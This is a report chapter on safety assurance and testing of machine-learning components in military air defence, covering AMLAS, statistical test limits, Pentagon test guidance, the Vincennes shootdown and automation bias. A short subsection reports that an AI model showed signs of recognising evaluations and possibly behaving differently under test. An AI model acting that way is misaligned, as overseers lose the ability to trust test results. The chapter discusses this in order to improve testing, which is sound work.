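When a system learns its behaviour from data, engineers can write requirements for the data and audit it against them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out four data properties to specify, using the example of a self-driving car in Britain that must recognise stop signs.

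The data must be relevant to the place of use. The example's images come from Germany, so developers have to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. The data must also be accurate, which depends on the people who label the images. It must be balanced, with enough examples of each kind of sign. Finally, it must be complete, covering the conditions in which the car will drive. The example lists six features, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations before counting different signs. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add artificial ones.

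Developers need three separate sets of data. They train the network on the first and use the second to choose between candidate networks. The third, called verification data, must come from people independent of the development team, because developers who had seen it could adjust the network to suit it. It should contain an unusually large share of difficult but realistic cases.

These rules restore part of the trace for the fictional battery. An auditor could start from the hazard of engaging a friendly aircraft, find the requirement about helicopters with dead transponders, and check that the recordings include each allied helicopter type in that condition. The trace ends at the recordings because the auditor cannot see what the network learned from them.

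An audit also covers only the features that someone thought to list. Before 2003, a team might well have left out the presence of another Patriot radar nearby, which Postol later suspected of causing false missile tracks. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have no agreed way to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

### AMLAS

Those data rules are one stage of a broader method from the University of York, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published its first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Safety engineers carry out the six stages alongside development and build a safety case for the learned component as they go. For the invented battery, the stages might produce this evidence:

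| Stage | Evidence for the invented battery |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the labelling function must do for the whole battery to be safe |
| 2. Requirements | A limit on false hostile labels for each allied aircraft type, at stated heights and in stated weather |
| 3. Data | Audited recordings that match those requirements |
| 4. Learning | A log of why developers chose this network, with their own test results |
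| 5. Verification | Results on tracks the developers have never seen, with mathematical proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the battery's own computer, and a plan for noticing when conditions change |

Engineers can easily lose part of the requirements between the first two stages. The car in York's example must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of video frames, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues turn all three limits into a minimum of 0.90 on a single combined score. They note that developers must then show that meeting this minimum guarantees the original limits. This is hard because a good result on one limit can hide a poor result on another, much as the battery's 97 percent accuracy could hide a type of helicopter that the network always mislabels.

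The deployment stage addresses a problem similar to the Dhahran fault. A vehicle's small computer may store each weight with fewer digits than the developers' machines do, which can make the network less accurate. Under AMLAS, engineers therefore repeat the verification tests on the computer that will run the network.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process requires. Other teams have applied it to a satellite wildfire alarm and to medical software. Users of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer discovered a hazard only after deployment. The system could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and the engineers had to go back to their original hazard analysis.

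These cases show that engineers can carry out the process, but not that it prevents accidents. AMLAS also sets no performance thresholds. A team must justify its limit on false hostile labels, for example, but AMLAS doesn't specify one, so two teams could follow every stage and accept very different networks.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers its method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, free, along with a prototype tool that assembles the safety case as engineers add documents. In 2026, AMLAS is still guidance rather than a military standard, though it has informed advice from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In April 2026, a safety engineer at the defence company Thales UK presented a way to align assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning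 applications* (Murali, 2026) describes demands that become stricter as people have less direct control.

The original method covers networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, as in the battery. It does not cover large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to software that learns by trial and error.

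### Proofs of robustness

Testing checks one input at a time, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. For neural networks, the usual aim is to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input cannot change the label the network assigns.

Suppose a simple classifier scores a track as 2 × speed − height, with both inputs scaled from 0 to 1, and labels it hostile if the score is positive. A track with speed 0.6 and height 0.8 scores 0.4. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the lowest score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is still positive. This proves that every track in that range gets the hostile label. If each input can vary by up to 0.2, the lowest score is 2 × 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the proof fails.

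A real network is harder to verify because each neuron outputs zero below a certain point and behaves differently above it. An exact proof has to cover both cases for every neuron that might switch. With 50 such neurons, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. Proof tools can rule out many combinations together or use approximate limits, but an approximate method may fail to prove a true property. Paterson and colleagues reported in 2025 that these techniques could not yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial products.

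Another limit, besides size, is that a small change in the input numbers may not correspond to any real-world change, while a realistic change, such as fog, alters many numbers at once. Some tools therefore let engineers vary the amount of fog directly. In York's illustration, the stop-sign detector meets its requirement until the fog reaches 0.5 on the tool's scale. But the proof applies only to the images in the verification set, and someone still has to decide how much real fog 0.5 represents.

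Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness. A network that labels every allied helicopter hostile, whatever its speed or height, is perfectly robust. The hypothetical battery's designers would need to combine robustness proofs with tests on aircraft whose identities are known. They might also choose a smaller, somewhat less accurate network to make the proofs possible.

### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

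In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI. The committee first examined the existing rules and concluded they were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's Aviation Week article *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. It is now writing a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

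The draft describes development as a W, or two Vs side by side. Engineers design and validate the learned model in the first V, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there in the second, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip for running neural networks. The second V relies heavily on existing standards such as DO-178C, so engineers would still use conventional methods on the ordinary code around the network.

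The first edition will cover only models that developers train on labelled data and do not change in service. It will leave out information security and human factors, and it will go no higher than level C. Engineers must still carry out a functional hazard analysis, and if the result calls for level A or B, they cannot use the standard. Level C requires only statement coverage of written code, so the standard will not cover the software for which aviation demands MC/DC.

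A wrong label from the fictional battery's network could be catastrophic, so the network would fall under level A unless independent safeguards justified a lower level. Even if the Army adopted the civil standard, the battery's designers would first have to add conventional protection around the network.

The committee states in its slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Reviewers can measure this, but an overall threshold is not enough for a weapon. They also need to know which aircraft the errors affect and how much statistical testing supports each figure.

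The standard is late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

Europe's civil regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is on a similar timetable. It proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. It had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and the ED-324 standard is likely to become an accepted way to comply. A separate draft of technical guidance, which was open for comment until August, explores reinforcement learning and operations with no person present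 (EASA, 2026).

### Military airworthiness guidance

The US military services approve their own aircraft, so they do not have to wait for the civil standard. The Air Force uses a handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, whose Section 15 covers computers and software. In October 2022, the Air Force's airworthiness office issued an advisory on learned software, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*.

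The advisory uses the term "complex functions" for neural networks and similar software. It acknowledges that they typically do not meet all of Section 15's expectations for verification, and that traditional analysis and testing may not be enough to assure them. The advisory does not ban them from safety-critical roles, but a program may have to design a special architecture and agree on a tailored version of the criteria. It recommends consulting the Air Force's specialists early.

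This is more candid than rating a network as less critical to avoid a code check, since the program has to acknowledge that the normal evidence is missing. But the advisory provides no data requirements, error limits or approved architectures to replace that evidence, and the Air Force does not appear to have published more detailed criteria since. As a result, one program might pair its network with a simple monitor that can take over, while another might persuade the specialists with test results.

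The advisory also treats complex functions as adaptive and often non-deterministic. A frozen network like the one in the invented battery is deterministic and does not adapt, but it still fails the normal checks.

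## How much testing supports a safety claim

Engineers learn little about a neural network by reading its code, so the argument for its safety rests largely on test results. The statistical limit on what those results can show is the same for learned components as for hand-written code, because it depends only on the numbers of trials and failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose software has the same unknown probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out any value of p so high that it would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

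(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the software fails once. If developers repair the fault that caused the failure, they have a new version, and testers should start counting again unless they can show that the repair changed nothing else. That is very hard to show for a retrained network.

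Software with a failure rate above the bound would rarely have passed the test, but that does not mean the tested software has a 95 percent chance of being safe enough.

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the network in the invented air defence battery calls none of 10,000 friendly tracks hostile. The bound on false hostile labels is three in 10,000. But if only 30 of those tracks came from allied helicopters with dead transponders, the bound for such helicopters is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent.

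Even that figure may be too low, because the 30 tracks might come from three flights by the same helicopter on one afternoon. A network that labels one track from a flight correctly will probably label the others correctly too, so the evidence could be worth little more than three clean trials, which give a bound of 63 percent.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Civil aviation often requires failure rates far below one in a million. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing could not demonstrate such rates. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure:

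| Copies under test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which uses the failures found so far to predict how reliable the software will be after more repairs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

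The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Testers therefore can't assume independence, and measuring such rare joint failures would take as long as testing a single highly reliable program.

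Systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The same applies to the hypothetical battery's network, since a computer that labels 1,000 recorded tracks a second could run three million trials in 50 minutes.

Engineers have enough computing time to test the network but too few recordings. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At one independent recording per sortie, collecting three million would take about 73 times as many sorties. Simulated tracks are easier to produce, but they support a claim about real aircraft only if engineers can show that the simulation reproduces whatever affects the network's labels.

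### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about software before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine this prior belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, first calculated what happens when testers have no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

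t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000.

Prior evidence improves these odds, but it has to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. They essentially have to believe it has those odds before they start testing. A developer's record seldom justifies such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, and testers knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92 percent, assuming the new product is similar to the old ones.

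Conservative Bayesian inference asks engineers for less. They state only a belief they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose code analysis and proofs have made the engineers 90 percent confident that the invented battery's air-corridor interlock has no faults at all. They do not guess how often a fault would cause a failure if one exists. If that probability is x, the chance of failure on the next trial after n clean ones is:

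0.1x(1 − x)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ)

A fault with a large probability x of causing failure on each trial would almost certainly have appeared during testing, while one with a tiny x would rarely matter. After n trials without a failure, the worst case is an x close to 1/n, where the chance of failure on the next trial is about 0.04/n. About 39,000 trials without a failure would bring this chance below one in a million. Engineers with no prior knowledge would need about a million to reach the same figure.

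The reduction in testing depends on the engineers' starting confidence of 90 percent. At 50 percent, they would need about 280,000 trials, and there is no agreed way to turn a code review into a percentage. The method also suits the interlock much better than the network. An interlock can be simple enough to have no faults, but nobody can start with 90 percent confidence that the network never mislabels a track when its contract allows three errors in a hundred.

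Neither reply refutes Butler and Finelli, who were writing about evidence from testing alone. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also acknowledges this limit. It strongly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but says that testers can rarely show extremely high reliability this way.

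Military requirements are often less strict than civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that armed forces accept complex technology because it protects them from the enemy, even though a simpler design would be less likely to fail on its own. The acceptable failure rate for a weapon also depends on how often it has a chance to fail.

### Exposure in the 2003 war

The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft in Iraq. If each of the 41,000 sorties passed each of the 60 fire units once, there were 2.46 million encounters. A one-in-a-million chance of misidentifying the aircraft at each encounter gives:

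41,000 × 60 × 0.000001 = 2.46 expected errors

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.46), or 91 percent.

The 91 percent figure depends on errors being independent, but the expected number does not. Errors with a shared cause, such as a faulty batch of transponders, tend to come in clusters. More wars would then have no errors and more would have several, even though the average stayed the same.

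The number of encounters is also uncertain. Many aircraft never came within range of most batteries. If the average sortie passed six fire units, the expected number of errors falls to about 0.25, and the chance of at least one error falls to 22 percent. But Patriot could reclassify a track as the aircraft moved, so one encounter could offer several chances for an error.

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Assuming 2.46 million encounters, that is one shootdown in about 1.2 million, slightly better than a failure rate of one in a million. To have a 95 percent chance of getting through a war of that size without an error, the system would need a failure rate of about one in 48 million. By the rule of three, testers would need 144 million trials without an error to show this.

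False alarms are a separate problem because real targets were so rare. Suppose the software wrongly reports an enemy missile on one friendly sortie in 1,000, counting all the batteries together. It would produce an average of about 41 false targets during the war, against nine real missiles. Even if it detected all nine, only 18 percent of its missile reports would be correct. The average would be the same if the errors were not independent, though a shared fault could bunch many of the false targets into one day.

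A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 could easily look harmless in a test. Testers who ran 1,000 independent friendly flights would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that false targets would not outnumber the nine real ones, they would need about 13,700 flights without a false alarm.

### When field data differ from test data

These calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the weapon will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. For example, short runs of the Patriot system did not reveal the clock error that built up over 100 hours at Dhahran. An engineer could have seen that running time mattered by reading the clock code, but could not learn this kind of thing by reading a neural network's weights.

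A network's error rate can rise sharply without any change to the network. Suppose the invented battery's network wrongly labels 40 percent of friendly helicopters with dead transponders as hostile, but only 0.1 percent of other friendly aircraft. These helicopters make up 1 percent of friendly tracks in peacetime recordings, so the network labels about 0.5 percent of all friendly tracks as hostile. If battle damage raises the helicopters' share to 10 percent, the network mislabels about 4.1 percent.

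Engineers can calculate this effect in advance if they have tested enough helicopters and can estimate the wartime mix. They can't calculate it for conditions missing from the test data, such as a new type of jamming. More trials under the old conditions would shrink the statistical bound but provide no evidence about the new ones.

### Enemies who search for failures

An enemy chooses flight paths deliberately, so an error rate measured by random testing may not hold in an attack. If the fictional battery's network labels one possible missile track in a million as friendly, random testing will probably miss the error. An enemy who finds that track can fly every missile along it, and the error rate in the next attack could be close to 100 percent. The failures would also be far from independent, because each success would encourage the enemy to use the same path again.

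The enemy could run millions of trials in private if it stole a copy of the network. Otherwise, it could still send cheap drones on different paths and watch which drones the battery fires at.

Testers therefore need to search for failures as an enemy would. Finding one proves that the system can fail. If they find none, they can report how long they searched and how much access they had to the network, but they can't use the rule of three to convert this into a failure rate.

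### Models that recognise tests

Some general-purpose AI models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 found more signs of this awareness than in earlier models, but gave little indication of how much it changed the model's behaviour.

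Even a million clean trials might reveal little about how a model behaves in the field if the model can tell that it is being tested. Testers could make their scenarios harder to tell apart from real use, for example by replaying records of past operations, and could compare the results with the model's behaviour after deployment.

The hypothetical battery's network labels tracks from a few measurements and cannot recognise a test. It can behave differently in a test only if the measurements differ. If the battery's makers added a language model to describe tracks to the operator, they would have to consider whether the model could recognise an exercise. Exercises are often easy to recognise because they tend to have scheduled times, familiar locations and standard call signs.

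### The Pentagon's test guidance

The US military divides testing into developmental testing, which helps engineers find problems and check a design against its specification, and operational testing, in which ordinary users try the weapon under realistic conditions. The military has issued separate guidance on AI for each.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Small changes in input can alter a model's output, and frequent updates make earlier results out of date, so test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing requirements that can be tested in practice, and using mathematical proofs alongside physical tests. It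 leaves fuller treatment of generative AI, reinforcement learning and safety engineering to later editions. A companion Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems.

For operational testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets mandatory procedures. It goes further than the York researchers' AMLAS method, which uses three sets of data, by requiring a fourth:

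| Data | Use | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes |
| Independent test | Evaluate performance in realistic operations | No |

The independent data must share no examples with the other sets. It must include situations unlike those in training and allow for false or corrupted inputs. Testers should expand it over time. For the invented battery, they might withhold recordings from an airfield the developers have never used, then add tracks with garbled IFF replies.

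Testers must also consider how an enemy might attack the model. The manual lists poisoning its data, deceiving it with crafted inputs, querying it to learn how it responds, and extracting information from it. After fielding, the program must monitor the system for changes that require new tests. Testers must support quick detection of changes in incoming data and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

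The test strategy must report accuracy, precision and recall. These can give very different impressions of the same weapon, as the example of 41 false alarms and nine missiles shows:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all classifications that are correct | 99.9 percent |
| Recall | Share of real missiles that the software reports | 100 percent |
| Precision | Share of missile reports that are correct | 18 percent |

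This software would meet a contract that specified only accuracy and recall. Precision also depends on how common missiles are in the test. If testers used as many missiles as friendly aircraft, the same software would have a precision of 99.9 percent.

These procedures address most of the weaknesses in ordinary test data, but the manual sets no minimum number of trials or maximum error rate. Each program has to define its own standard for adequate testing. A program could therefore keep its test data separate and still have only 30 helicopter tracks. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature, so it would cover the battery's network but not the language-model assistant.

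### Cuts to the operational test office

The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the services' testing and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included failed tests of the Sergeant York, an Army air defense gun.

In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said in his memo that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (quoted in Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

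GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the congressional watchdog that also investigated the Dhahran failure, shows how the number of authorised civilian posts changed:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| All other posts | 70 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The land warfare team, which would probably oversee the fictional battery, had regained only one of its 15 lost posts by January. Other counts of the original staff are higher. An August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian positions, citing GAO's briefing slides. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees.

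The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that staff were still taking on more programs, some in areas where they lacked expertise. For about two months, they had no access to a contractor's central store of test data. GAO said the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight, and warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

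The services still conduct their own tests, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That may be true for a familiar weapon with experienced testers, but it is less reassuring for a learned component because the manual leaves so much to each program's judgement. An outside reviewer might ask why 30 helicopter tracks are enough, which a program manager with a deadline has little reason to do.

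Some weapons may receive little outside review. The Warren letter, citing GAO, says only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one fast-track purchasing route were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. GAO also heard concerns that the services might be using that route to avoid operational testing. A different Pentagon office, which oversees the military's use of AI, had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions, GAO finds* (Oliverio, 2026).

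The operational test office may face more cuts, as the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office has also removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Those reports included unclassified annual findings on major weapons, which people outside the Pentagon could use to check whether a program's tests supported its claims.

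## Human operators as a safeguard

When tests cannot show that a classifier is accurate enough, weapon designers often rely on the operator to notice a wrong label and refuse to fire. The hypothetical air defence battery works this way. The operator makes it safer only if he or she can tell a wrong label from a right one within ten seconds and is willing to act on that judgement.

### The USS Vincennes

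On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was climbing normally on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai. The ship's crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The USS Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and records the radar data and what operators do at their consoles. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared those recordings with the crew's memories.

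The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats at the time. One of its two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor in the room where the crew tracked aircraft. The airliner took off 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship.

Aegis recorded only a civilian IFF code from the airliner. But one operator was also using a separate IFF display, which picked up replies from a distance the operator set by hand. The operator left it set to the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner departed. The investigators thought the display could have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather was carrying signals unusually far. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large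 screen.

The crew then got the aircraft's height wrong:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height in the ship's data (feet) | Heights crew members later recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800 |

In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported over the voice circuit, eventually yelling, that the aircraft was descending, although the petty officer's own console showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence was directly in front of a console showing the same figures but passed on the report without checking them. The large screens the captain used could not show height.

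Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort information to fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. Aegis had first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then changed it to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also examines whether the crew confused the two numbers.

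Department of Defense investigators found that no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131, and they ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships. Someone could still have asked about the airliner's old number, 4474. The investigators' timeline shows that an operator briefly selected a track with that number, which was 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots. The crew reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots when it was about 380, so a mix-up is plausible. Whether or not one occurred, several consoles showed the airliner's correct altitude.

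Captain Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, but he was mostly occupied with the boats. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The air defence adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When another officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

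Vincennes also asked the regional naval commander for approval. The commander agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but had no usable live data link and could not check the identification, so this second approval added no new information. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, members of the crew had recognised an airliner, and the captain had judged the aircraft harmless. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture and did not pass on this assessment.

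Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have been decisive, because a fighter could also have attacked from 13,000 feet and the aircraft had not answered any warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis data had been his only source of information.

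*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its answer. The investigation does not support this. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. It supplied a height, a speed and an IFF code, and the crew had to work out what they meant. A classifier like the example battery's might have helped by labelling a steadily climbing aircraft with a civilian code as an airliner. Vincennes is therefore evidence against relying on an operator and evidence that automation can sometimes correct one.

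Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and making the identification friend or foe (IFF) display automatically follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would make operator mistakes less likely without requiring operators to concentrate harder.

### Supervising Patriot

Patriot crews made a different error in 2003 by trusting a computer that was wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Army researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

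Hawley argues that automation turned Patriot's operators from controllers into supervisors. Operators who control a weapon by hand know what is happening because they take part in every step, whereas supervisors watch a computer take those steps and intervene if something goes wrong. To do this well, supervisors have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens and also keep a broad picture of the airspace. People are very poor at this kind of monitoring. They notice problems late and then need time to work out what is going on.

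Supervisors also lose skill because they get less practice at the tasks the computer has taken over, as airline pilots do when they rely heavily on automated flight controls. Yet they need to know more than before. A Patriot operator has to know how to fight an air battle and also understand how the software classifies tracks, so as to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews, although tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army assumed operators would compensate for these errors but never tested whether they could. The official Army inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

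The British board of inquiry estimated that the crew in the Tornado shootdown had about one minute, while Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different events. If Hawley's figure is right, the crew had no more time than the fictional battery's operator.

Hawley thinks a short course can teach crews drills but not when to distrust the computer. They need repeated practice on difficult cases, for long enough to learn where the automation works and where it fails. Simulators help, but the extreme situations in which an operator matters most are the hardest to reproduce. The Army tends to move people to other jobs before they become proficient. According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the research team asked for more "expertise" instead of more "training" because crews had to think critically about an unfolding situation.

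Crews in a 2006 test of new Patriot software completed their scheduled training without reaching the performance goals, and conditions like those behind the 2003 shootdowns were still common. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Even so, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units. The Army classed soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance, which made it easier to set aside.

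The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and had them practise situations like those of 2003, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and doubts that anyone knows how much training would be adequate.

This evidence comes from one weapon, Patriot, and mostly from studying accidents after they happened. Hawley had also warned against Patriot's automatic mode long before the war, so the shootdowns confirmed a view he already held. The argument is stronger because the problems recurred in 2006, when researchers observed the crews directly. Hawley does not want to remove the automation, because operators who insist on checking every step could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack and let missiles through.

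*Machine Failing* (2024) looks beyond the operators and traces the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in how software was bought and developed. It also examines the destroyer USS John McCain's 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. When a program relies on operators to catch errors, they can easily be blamed afterwards for a design that gave them little chance to do so.

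### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when the operator of the hypothetical battery approves a false hostile label. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The operator would make this error by overlooking a missile that the network had labelled friendly.

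Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

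The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit. Nobody would die if they chose the wrong target, and the survey took them a median of 12 minutes.

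Civilian research also suggests that automation bias depends on the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, so the workers had little reason to check the advice they got. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Three other studies did find some bias among experts on realistic tasks, but the evidence was much weaker.

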